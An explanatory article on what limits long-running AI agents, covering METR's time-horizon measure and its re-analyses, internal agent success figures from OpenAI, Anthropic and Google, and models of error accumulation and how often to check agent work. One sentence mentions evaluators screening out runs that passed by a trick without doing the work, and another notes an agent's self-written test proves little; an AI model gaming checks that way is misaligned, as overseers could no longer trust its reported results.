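# What limits long-running AI agents: delegation, checking, budgets and trust

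## What a long-running agent is and how its reach is measured

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop. It chooses an action, such as opening a file or running a command, reads the result, and chooses again, until it stops or is stopped. Unlike a chatbot, which waits for a new message after each answer, an agent can take hundreds of actions on a single instruction, and agents now work for hours or days without a person watching. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it works for. An unattended run is a stretch of work during which no person reads, approves or corrects anything.

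How long an agent can usefully run depends on the model, how clearly the principal hands over the work, who or what checks the result, how much computation the agent may use, and how far the principal trusts it. There is disagreement about which of these factors limits a run first. Much of the debate starts from the time horizon, a measurement that the research nonprofit METR introduced in 2025.

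### One task from instruction to result

Suppose a company's accounting program prints wrong totals on invoices that mix two currencies, and the principal tells an agent to find the cause, fix it and add a test that would catch the fault if it came back. The instruction goes first to the harness, the software around the model. (METR and others also use the word "scaffold".) A language model by itself only produces text. The harness gives it the instruction and a list of tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, such as one that reads a file, the harness carries out the request and adds the result to a running record. It then calls the model again with the longer record. The harness ends the loop when the model's output indicates that the job is finished or when the run reaches a limit.

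The record consists of tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. A token is often a word or part of one, and suppliers charge by the token. The model keeps no memory of the job between calls and has only what the harness gives it, so the record has to contain everything the model needs. The context window, the most text the model can take into account at once, limits the record's size. If the window holds 200,000 tokens and each round of request and result adds 2,000, the window is full after 100 rounds, and the invoice fault may be only half repaired.

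The usual remedy is compaction, in which the harness has the model summarise the work so far, drops the full record and continues from the summary. A 5,000-token summary leaves room for another 97 rounds, but the agent loses whatever the summary omits. Suppose the agent found in round 12 that rounding each line of the invoice before adding broke refunds. If the summary leaves that out, the agent may try the same thing again in round 130. The loss matters most on jobs that need long runs. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of measurements, describes the typical multi-hour task as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems. Those problems make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

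Eventually the new test passes, the agent writes a short report, and the loop ends. The passing test doesn't guarantee that the invoices are now right, because the agent wrote the test itself.

### Running time, task length and time alone

Suppose the agent spent 40 minutes on the invoices, a job that would have taken a programmer new to the code three hours. The harness asked the principal to approve a command about every ten minutes, so the agent never worked alone for longer than that. Forty minutes, three hours and ten minutes are all valid answers to how long the agent can work, and people often confuse them.

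METR says its time horizon measures how difficult a task is, in units of human working time, not how long agents can act autonomously. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), a paper on the economics of coding agents, makes the same distinction.

The time a person would need for a task, the time an agent spends running, and the time it works alone can differ widely. On tasks they complete, agents are typically several times faster than people, partly because they take fewer actions, often writing code in one attempt that a person would reach by trial and error. A task that is long for a person can therefore be a short run for an agent. A run can also be long when the work is easy. METR treats a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems could be split among a thousand workers. An agent could spend a week on them without facing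 any single problem that would take a person long. Time alone also depends partly on what the principal decides. A cautious bank may approve every step of an agent that could have managed a day's work, while a careless user may leave a poor agent running all night.

### How METR computes a time horizon

An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes successfully half the time. Kwa, West, Becker and colleagues (2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what ordinary benchmark scores meant for real work. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) explains that they chose length because agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with the skill or knowledge needed for any single one.

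To measure how long a task takes, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do it while being timed. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. The task length is the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task length is two hours (the square root of 1 × 4), whereas an ordinary average would be two and a half. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, put the typical number of human attempts at about four per task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's estimate instead.

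Next, METR tests agents on the same tasks. It puts a model in a harness, adjusts the harness on a small separate set of tasks, and then runs the agent six independent times on every task in the main suite, with a limit on tokens and time for each run. A program marks each run as a pass or fail. Staff look for runs that passed by a trick instead of doing the work, and they check that the agent had enough tokens.

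The last step is a curve. Alexander Barry, in a March 2026 post for METR, sets out the formula. For a task that takes a person time *t*, the predicted chance of success is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

where *h* and β are numbers fitted separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h* the exponent is zero and *p* is one half, so *h* is the 50% horizon. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks grow longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from one hour to two costs an agent as much, in log-odds of success, as going from ten hours to twenty. Solving for *t* gives the horizon at any other success rate:

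*t* = *h* × (1/*p* − 1)^(1/β)

The 80% horizon is *h* × (1/4)^(1/β), where *h* is the 50% horizon. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in early 2026, put *h* at about 12 hours, and β works out to roughly 0.6. The 80% horizon is then about 70 minutes, a tenth of the 50% horizon, so anyone who wants the agent to succeed four times in five instead of one in two has to give it much shorter tasks.

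In March 2025 the best agents had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes, and Kwa, West and colleagues found that this figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a January 2026 revision that expanded the suite from 170 tasks to 228, gives the same doubling time for the whole period but shorter ones for recent years, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. The horizon rose from about four minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, from March 2023, to 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which is seven and a half doublings in three years.

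### What a horizon leaves out

METR has worked to explain the limits of these numbers. Task lengths are based on how long the work takes people with little context. A two-hour task is one that a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project would be quicker, so an eight-hour horizon represents less than a day of work for an experienced employee. The tasks are also more self-contained and better specified than most jobs, and a program can score them. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their results dropped substantially when the scoring was holistic instead of algorithmic.

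Time horizons also differ between kinds of work. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but horizons for visual computer use are 40 to 100 times shorter. He puts Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

Even within the suite, an agent can succeed reliably at some tasks as long as its 50% horizon and fail reliably at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes in METR's original measurements. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across the whole suite. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs at a task, the runs all passed or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs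 were independent and the chance of success depended only on the task's length. A second try therefore often repeats the first result, and a principal who learns which jobs an agent handles reliably has information that the horizon does not provide.

Kwa warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean that people can delegate all tasks shorter than that. Where reliability is critical and errors are hard to spot, a task may need a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating. The formula above would put the 98% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about one minute. That figure deserves little weight, because the curve fits badly at the very short end, and by Kwa's estimate measuring a 99% horizon would require around 300 highly varied tasks in each band of lengths, more than the entire suite holds. Still, it gives an idea of how much shorter the tasks an agent can safely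 be left to do might be than the tasks it can often do. Kwa adds that doubling the horizon does not double the degree of automation, because an agent that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take more human labour to fix.

### Above sixteen hours, and the re-analyses

By early 2026, the agents were nearly too capable for METR's task suite to measure. The suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them, and no task was longer than 30 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour estimate. When METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

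Barry's post shows that estimates at the top of the scale can depend heavily on a few task results. Leaving out the tasks that METR had made public cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to just over seven, almost entirely because of five machine-learning research tasks. When Barry altered the data so that the model had passed every task under 15 minutes, the estimate fell to nine hours, even though this record was strictly better than the real one. This happened because a few surprising failures on easy tasks make the fitted curve shallower, so it crosses the 50% line at a longer task length, and removing those failures makes the curve steeper. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added far longer and more open-ended tasks in November 2026, in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,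 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

Outside researchers also tested whether the trend depends on the method used to measure it. Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at UC Berkeley, dropped the assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Instead, they fitted a single flexible curve, a spline, that converts human time into difficulty for all 26 models at once. The curve is nearly flat between two and 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold jumps. Their version predicted held-out results better than the standard fit on all twelve of their measures. Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of two to 15 minutes, and the old and new curves nearly coincide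 for the strongest models, so the correction matters mainly for earlier models. Nguyen and Fithian do not challenge the exponential growth, but they see no reason why the straight line should continue into tasks longer than the suite contains.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned METR's human times. METR treats each one as exactly known, although it may be based on a few attempts or a guess. Accounting for that uncertainty changed the doubling times by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the spread between one person and another would shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%. Barry's rough correction for noise in task lengths would instead lower the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 by 25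 to 40%.

If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor, but the doubling time stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one that METR's public data cannot rule out, which is that more skilled people may have attempted the harder tasks. The choice of tasks probably matters more. When METR switched to a new task suite, which also covered fewer models, the estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found four statistical models that fit the past equally well but give very different forecasts. The curve is also a poor guide to how errors build up within a single run. Using it that way assumes that the start of a long task resembles a short one, which proved false in a controlled test in *Within-task hazards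 of AI agents* (2026).

A larger problem for anyone deciding how long to leave an agent alone is that METR's tests remove most of what a principal has to arrange. The instruction is complete, a program checks the answer, and staff make sure the agent has enough tokens. In an office, an agent with a 12-hour horizon may still need attention every 20 minutes. The cause could be ability, since office work is messier than test work. It could equally be a vague instruction, a result that nobody can check without much effort, a budget that ran out, or a principal who is afraid to leave the agent alone.

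## What agents finish in tests and in real work

In November 2026, METR reported that the best public models it tested on a new collection of tasks could complete work that takes a person about a week. Two days earlier, OpenAI had reported that the agents its own researchers use completed fewer than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. These results are hard to reconcile because both sets of agents run on recent frontier models.

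### METR's longer tests

Kinniment and colleagues published METR's update on 20 November. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites the news site The Information as reporting that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of task the best models can complete doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The work-week figure presumably refers to tasks that models finish 50% of the time, the success rate METR usually uses. The doubling time is about 110 days, between METR's two January estimates of 131 days (since 2023) and 89 days (since 2024), so the results on longer tasks show no sign of a slowdown.

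METR also gave the models tasks that call for judgment, chosen because they matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI ability and METR's researchers scored the designs. The staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The first task is hard, since few people could design a test that METR would want to use, but both results suggest that the models are weak at tasks that call for judgment.

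A likely reason is the way developers train these models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. This works best when a program can score each attempt quickly, as in coding and mathematics. A choice of research direction may take months to evaluate, and people may disagree about it even then. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies the reliability of AI evaluations, was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed METR's move towards more creative tests.

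### How OpenAI measured its own agents

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the fullest public figures on real work. The company released it on 18 November as a follow-up to a September report of the same name. Both reports cover OpenAI's research organisation, where the company calls everyone a researcher, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

In September, OpenAI described how it used an AI agent as a classifier to judge whether coding agents had succeeded at tasks researchers gave them. The classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need. It excluded tasks whose outcome remained uncertain and omitted chart points that represented fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

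Dropping the uncertain cases could change the success rate a good deal. Suppose that 40 out of 100 tasks have an unclear outcome and that agents succeed at 46% of the other 60. The true success rate would be 28% if every unclear case was a failure and 68% if every one was a success. The unclear cases are also unlikely to be a random sample, because work that is hard to judge tends to be open-ended, and METR found models weakest at open-ended work.

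The November figures count only the tasks that agents completed without a person stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows of the table below. The last two rows are a rough conversion of those rates into time horizons, using METR's formula and treating every task in the shorter band as 2.8 hours long and every task in the longer band as 5.7 hours long.

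| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 human hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 human hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The 80% horizons are only a guide, because two bands are too few for a proper fit and these horizons lie far outside the range of the data. The 50% horizon for October is more reliable because the success rate in the shorter band was already close to 50%. Assuming a 40-hour work week, METR's figure is about 18 times as long.

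The conversion also suggests that the two horizons grew at different speeds. The 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6 in seven months, doubling about every five months, which is somewhat slower than METR's doubling time of 3.6 months. The 80% horizon hardly changed. Agents got much better at long tasks that they had usually failed, but the longest task a researcher could hand over with reasonable confidence still took around 15 minutes.

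In September OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The 35% success rate on tasks of four to eight hours doesn't contradict this, because it counts only what agents did alone, on whatever tasks researchers chose to give them.

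Human help made a large difference. Over the six months before the September report, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band involved at least one human intervention. If that was also true in March, and if OpenAI counted tasks the same way in both reports, agents completed more than 26% of these tasks in March with or without help, compared with 13% alone. Some of the assisted tasks might have succeeded anyway, so the help may not account for the whole difference.

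### Changes in what researchers delegate

OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks changed between March and October. Some of the improvement may come from researchers learning what to hand over.

Suppose agents always succeed at 70% of one kind of task and 10% of another. In March, researchers don't yet know which is which, and only a fifth of the tasks they delegate are of the first kind, so the overall success rate is 22%. By October they have learned, and three fifths are of the first kind. The success rate is now 46%, even though the agents have not improved. The real agents certainly did improve over those months, but the figures don't show how much of the rise came from that improvement and how much from better delegation.

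The mix of tasks could also have hidden some progress. OpenAI said in September that researchers were increasingly delegating longer and higher-level tasks. People who trust an agent more tend to give it harder work, which lowers its success rate. Grouping tasks by length removes part of this effect, but two tasks that would each take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an agent.

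EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI estimated agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing inference and serving code, the software that runs a finished model and delivers its answers to users. A monitoring agent mostly has to notice when a number goes wrong, while serving code has to be fast, correct and compatible with a large system that other people are changing at the same time.

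In October, agents' success rate was 11 percentage points lower on tasks in the four-to-eight-hour band than on those in the two-to-four-hour band. The difference between monitoring and serving code was 54 points. On the log-odds scale of METR's formula, that is as large as the effect of making a task about 40 times longer. The comparison is rough because monitoring jobs may also be shorter on average. Even so, the kind of work seems to predict an agent's success better than the number of hours the work would take a person.

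### How much the agents run

OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily despite the agents' low success rates on long tasks. Before June 2026, the agents' total running time was less than the researchers' working time. By mid-August, the research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, of eight hours each, for every human workday. In October, according to The Rundown AI, the average was 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, or about 46 hours.

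The 46 hours in a day is the combined time of several agents running at once. In October, more than two thirds of researchers had an average daily peak of at least four simultaneous agents. In the September report, OpenAI's count of simultaneous agents included subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task, so a count of four doesn't necessarily mean that a person was following four separate jobs.

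Spending rose even faster than running time. At the list prices outside customers pay, the median researcher used just over $600 of computation a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. The heaviest users spent up to $23,000 a day, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. List prices overstate OpenAI's own costs, but they measure how much computation researchers choose to use.

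Running time and spending are poor measures of how good an agent's work is. An agent that makes no progress all night adds as much running time as one that finds a fault. Falling demand for human help is a better sign that agents save people work. In 2026, attendance fell at the regular sessions that several OpenAI teams held to help researchers with their experiments, and one team ended its sessions to work on other system improvements. Posts also fell in a main internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions went instead. Researchers can check this kind of troubleshooting at once by seeing whether the experiment runs.

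High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of the output of OpenAI's agents between January and August, although their output grew in every category of AI research work. OpenAI took these categories from a classification by Epoch AI, a research organisation, which runs from deciding what to work on, through building and running experiments, to communicating the findings. Researchers interviewed for the November report criticised the agents' research judgment and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that the study sampled, but said that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped produce key insights for training that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

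Yet in a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of the team's staff in exchange for three months of access to the best agents. This suggests that an agent that fails at two-thirds of long tasks can still be very valuable to someone who can give it many tasks and discard the failures.

### Anthropic's and Google's figures

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude completed most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The estimate weights each task by the time a person would need for it and relies partly on Claude's own ratings. In one of Anthropic's examples, Claude found and fixed the fault in a broken data pipeline, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it.

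OpenAI's success rate is a share of the tasks that people delegated, while Anthropic's 26% is a share of all the work. If a company's researchers delegated only one very carefully chosen task in 20, agents could succeed at 90% of those tasks and still lead less than 5% of the company's work. Anthropic also counts supervised work, which OpenAI's figures for unassisted tasks exclude. So the 26% doesn't show whether Claude would do better or worse than OpenAI's agents on a four-hour task.

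Outsiders have had little chance to find out what agents finish in real work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative.

Google has begun to publish figures closer to OpenAI's in the model card for Gemini 4 (a model card is a developer's published description of a model). In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam (2026) used both companies' figures to test forecasts based on METR's chart.

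### Naam's comparison

Naam compares horizons at 80% success inside OpenAI and Google with estimates of what METR would have measured for the same models. Forecasters derive these estimates from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines the results of many benchmarks into a single number. Naam finds that the estimated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. The original *AI 2027* scenario, an influential forecast of very rapid progress, implied horizons more than 110 times as long as either company's.

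In another of Naam's comparisons, the index implies a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models as of 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the rough 13 to 16 minutes in the table. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than either the index or *AI 2027* would predict.

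Naam blames the way people build benchmarks. A benchmark needs tasks that a program can mark as passed or failed, which favours clear-cut problems over the messy ones common in everyday work. Naam thinks forecasters did the best they could without data from real work, but should change their forecasts now that such data exists.

Naam's post also responds to three objections. One is that ECI may be the wrong index, and this objection has merit for the largest ratios. METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 put the 80% horizon at a tenth of the 50% horizon. If the same holds for a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, its 80% horizon is about four hours, far below the 26.7 hours derived from the index. Four hours is still 20 times OpenAI's internal 12 minutes, but that ratio is closer to Naam's 33 than to 133.

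Another objection is that some tasks in real work are impossible. A researcher may ask an agent to make a method work when it can't. In METR's earlier suite, by contrast, most tasks had been completed by at least one person. Impossible tasks matter much more at 80% success than at 50%. If one real task in six is impossible, an agent must succeed at 96% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If the curve is as shallow as OpenAI's October figures suggest, impossible tasks alone would make the 80% horizon about 15 times shorter, but would shorten the 50% horizon by less than half.

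A modest share of impossible tasks could therefore account for much of Naam's 33-fold gap, but not most of the 18-fold gap at 50% success, which would still be about tenfold without them. The share is unknown. Agents succeeded at 79% of monitoring tasks, so at most about a fifth of those were impossible, but the share may well be different for research tasks with an uncertain answer.

Anthropic may be far ahead of the companies in Naam's comparison, but that would not explain the gap at OpenAI, whose GPT-6 Astra is one of the models with a horizon of about a work week in METR's tests. Naam criticises Anthropic for not releasing the data that would show whether it is that far ahead.

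### What could account for the gap

The mix of tasks in each sample could explain much of the gap. If moving from serving code to monitoring has the same effect as making a task 40 times shorter, a test suite made up mainly of jobs that suit agents could overstate the horizon in an office by as much as Naam found. OpenAI's researchers also presumably give agents the work they expect them to do well, so agents would probably succeed on less than 46% of all the two-to-four-hour tasks those researchers do.

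Context affects both how well an agent does and the human time it is measured against. A METR task comes with everything needed to solve it, but a researcher's request may depend on last month's failed experiment or a conversation in a corridor, which the agent can't take into account unless somebody describes it. METR also times people who are new to a task. If a job takes a researcher on the project three hours and would take a newcomer nine, OpenAI might count it as a three-hour task, while METR would count it as a nine-hour one. If newcomers generally took three times as long, the 18-fold gap would shrink to sixfold, even though the agents' abilities hadn't changed.

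Vague goals also make real work harder for agents. A request like "Find out why training is slower this week" leaves open how much slowness matters, which changes are acceptable and when to stop looking. Test designers have to settle such questions before they can score an agent. In an office, the principal often settles them only after seeing a first attempt, and may then decide that the agent failed even though its guess was reasonable.

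The work may also be judged more strictly, in a way closer to the holistic scoring that lowered agents' results in METR's tests. A colleague may refuse to accept code that passes every test, and the complaints about slop suggest that this happens at OpenAI. OpenAI's success rates may not reflect this, because an AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and it could have been more lenient than the researchers were.

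These causes have different remedies. A principal can write down missing context and make a vague goal precise, though that takes time the agent was supposed to save. If an agent does the work badly even with a full briefing, only a better model can help. OpenAI's figures on interventions are more direct evidence of which cause is responsible than its success rates are, but they don't include the reason for each intervention. A researcher may have stepped in to supply a fact the agent could not have known, change the goal, or catch a mistake the agent should not have made, and only the mistake clearly counts against the model.

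## How errors accumulate over a long run, and how often to check

A mistake early in a run can spoil everything an agent builds on it, and a longer run gives the agent more chances to make mistakes. Even an agent that seldom errs will fail most jobs if they are long enough and nobody catches its errors. An agent's hazard rate is its chance, per hour of work, of making an error that spoils the result. This rate determines how fast the chance of success falls as a job gets longer, and how often the work is worth checking.

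### A constant hazard rate

The simplest assumption is that the rate never changes. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, tried it on METR's first set of results. If λ is the hazard rate per hour, with hours measured by how long a person would need, the chance of getting through *t* hours without a fatal error is

*S*(*t*) = e^(−λ*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*T*50)

where *T*50 = ln 2 / λ is the 50% time horizon. Radioactive decay follows the same formula, and *T*50 corresponds to the half-life. An agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours has a hazard rate of about 1.7% an hour. It has even odds of finishing a 40-hour job, one chance in four of finishing an 80-hour job and one in eight of finishing a 120-hour job.

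The longest task that an agent completes with probability *p* is *T*50 × ln *p* / ln 0.5, where *T*50 is its 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is therefore 0.32 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is 0.15 of it, and the 99% horizon is about 0.014 of it. For the agent with a 40-hour 50% horizon, that is 13 hours at 80%, 6 hours at 90% and 35 minutes at 99%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's data roughly as well as METR's own, which has an extra parameter. One would expect a constant failure rate if a task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed and agents were bad at recovering from earlier mistakes. People seem to do better. METR's human testers succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half and more than 20% of the time on 12-hour tasks, where a constant failure rate would give 0.4%. (Ord gives this figure as 6%, but 12 hours is eight half-lives, not four.) People may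 be better at repairing their own errors, though Ord points out that a mixture of stronger and weaker workers would produce the same pattern.

### What the published horizons show

The model's prediction is easy to test because METR publishes 80% horizons as well as 50% ones. The figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet come from Ord, and those for o3 and GPT-5 come from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on LessWrong. The last row uses METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6.

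| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (model predicts 0.32) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.22 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | about 70 minutes | 0.10 |

All four ratios are too low for a constant hazard rate. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* reports that in METR's January 2026 data, the ratio was a quarter or less for nine of the ten models with horizons above 100 minutes. This means agents fail short tasks more often than a constant hazard rate would predict from their 50% horizons.

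In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* replaced the constant hazard rate with a formula that has one more parameter, *S*(*t*) = 2^(−(*t*/*T*50)^*k*), in which a *k* below 1 means that the hazard rate falls as the task goes on. The best fit was around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With *k* at 0.6, an agent with a 40-hour horizon has a 99% horizon of about two minutes, compared with 35 minutes under a constant rate. METR's own curve fits slightly better than this formula and puts the 99% horizon about 20 times as long, so Ord considers horizons at that level of reliability deeply uncertain.

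The falling curve could come from differences between tasks, so it doesn't show that an agent becomes safer as it works. Suppose an agent has a half-life of four hours on half of all tasks and 400 hours on the other half, with a constant hazard rate within every task. Its overall 50% horizon is just under 20 hours and its 80% horizon is about three, a ratio of 0.15. The agent fails the hard tasks early, so most of the long tasks it completes are easy ones. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that constant rates that differ between tasks could produce any curve of METR's type with a ratio of a quarter or less. Simulated data with a constant rate within each task gave a fitted *k* of 0.53. Ord had already warned of this effect in a footnote to his first paper.

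### What a second attempt is worth

Differences between tasks also reduce the value of trying again. If every attempt at a task had an independent 50% chance of success, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time. But GPT-5 always passed about a third of the METR tasks close to its horizon and always failed another third. If it has a 50% chance on each attempt at the rest, three attempts produce at least one success on only 62.5% of all the tasks, and no number of attempts can raise that above two thirds. To use those successes, the principal also needs a way to tell which attempts succeeded.

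The same pattern makes an agent more likely to repeat a success. If attempts were independent, an agent with a 50% success rate would pass all four attempts at a task 6% of the time. With METR's three groups, it would do so about 35% of the time.

Repeated runs also give some evidence about how the hazard rate changes during a task. Four runs of a one-hour task contain as much work as one run of a four-hour task. If the hazard rate were constant within each task, and long tasks were no harder per hour than short ones, the chance that all four short runs succeed would equal the chance that the long one does. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría in which a single run only about 2.4 times as long as a short one was as risky as four short runs. So the risk seems to grow faster than the amount of work, which is the opposite of what a falling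 hazard rate would suggest. The finding is fragile, because in the paper's own estimates nine of ten frontier models departed clearly from a constant rate when all tasks were included, but none did when the analysis was limited to tasks on which METR had timed people.

METR's data can't show whether the rate rises during a run or whether long tasks are harder from the start, so the paper reports a test on a task where every step could be scored. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous answer. Some chains had 24 steps and others had 48, with the same first 24. In one experiment with 100 chains and eight runs at each length, the model got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the chain ended there, but in 72% when the chain continued to 48. Most of the drop came from the longer lists of numbers in the instruction. A second open model,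 gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop at 48 and 96 steps.

When the model instead received the correct answer to step 24 and did the remaining steps as a new task, its error rate went back to that of a short chain. These were small models doing sums, and the size of the effect may be quite different for a coding agent. But the result suggests that starting fresh from a verified intermediate result can lower the chance of an error at each later step, as well as limit the damage from an error.

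### How often to check

A verifier is anything that judges whether work is right, such as a test, a proof checker, another model or a person. If a verifier examines the work every τ hours and finds an error, the agent only has to redo the work done since the previous check. Checking more often reduces the work redone after each error but spends more effort on checking work that was fine. The constant-rate model gives the value of τ that best balances the two.

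A stretch of τ hours is right with probability e^(−λτ), so the agent needs e^(λτ) attempts at it on average. Each attempt costs τ hours of work plus a check that costs *C*. Dividing by τ gives the cost of each hour of finished work:

(1 + *C*/τ) e^(λτ)

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which happens when τ² + *C*τ = *C*/λ. The positive solution is

τ = (−*C* + √(*C*² + 4*C*/λ)) / 2

For a cheap check this is close to √(*C*/λ), so checks that cost four times as much should come about half as often.

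Suppose a job takes 200 hours, a check takes half an hour, and the agent has a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about the work week that Kinniment and colleagues reported for the best models in their tests. Without checks, the job lasts five half-lives, so the agent succeeds one time in 32. The formula gives a best interval between checks of 5.1 hours. With a check every five hours, the agent works for about 218 hours, including 18 hours of redone work, and the checks take about 22 more. The total is 240 hours, 20% more than the job would take without errors or checks.

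That result assumes that the checks catch every error. A verifier's miss rate is the share of faulty work that it lets through. The table shows the overhead with perfect checks. It also shows the chance that the whole job is right if the miss rate is one faulty stretch in five and nothing later reveals the error.

| Hours between checks | Extra cost with perfect checks | Chance that the whole job is right at a 20% miss rate |
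|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 50% |
| 2.5 | 25% | 49% |
| 5 | 20% | 49% |
| 10 | 25% | 48% |
| 20 | 45% | 45% |

Halving or doubling the best interval between checks adds only about five percentage points to the overhead, so a principal doesn't need to know the hazard rate precisely. The miss rate, the share of errors the verifier lets through, matters far more. Checking five times as often barely improves the result, because the verifier still misses a fifth of the errors. With a 20% miss rate, checking extends a 40-hour horizon to about 200 hours, which is the length of the job. To be 90% sure of the whole job, the principal would need checks that miss no more than about 3% of faulty stretches. To be 99% sure, the miss rate could be no more than about 0.3%.

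The example also assumes a constant hazard rate. With Ord's later formula and *k* at 0.6, the unchecked job would succeed about one time in six, not one in 32. The example also assumes that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first, which METR's repeated runs contradict. In the extreme case, the agent either always or never succeeds at a given five-hour stretch. About three of the 40 stretches would then fail however often the agent tried, and a person would have to do about 17 hours of the work. The checks would still be useful because they would identify the stretches that the person needed to do.

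A check probably takes longer when there is more to read. If each check took half an hour plus a tenth of the time the agent spent on the work being checked, the best interval would stay near five hours, but the extra cost would rise to about 31%. The calculation also uses the same hourly cost for checking and for the agent's work. If a person does the checking at ten times the agent's hourly cost, the best interval is nearly 15 hours.

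The 40-hour horizon is the least certain input. If METR's horizons are off by a factor of 2.3, as ErnestScribbler found they could be, the best interval between checks could be anywhere from 3.3 to 7.9 hours. The gap between tests and real work is wider than that. OpenAI's October results imply a horizon of 2.2 hours, at which the agent would need a check about once an hour and the job would cost twice as much as error-free work.

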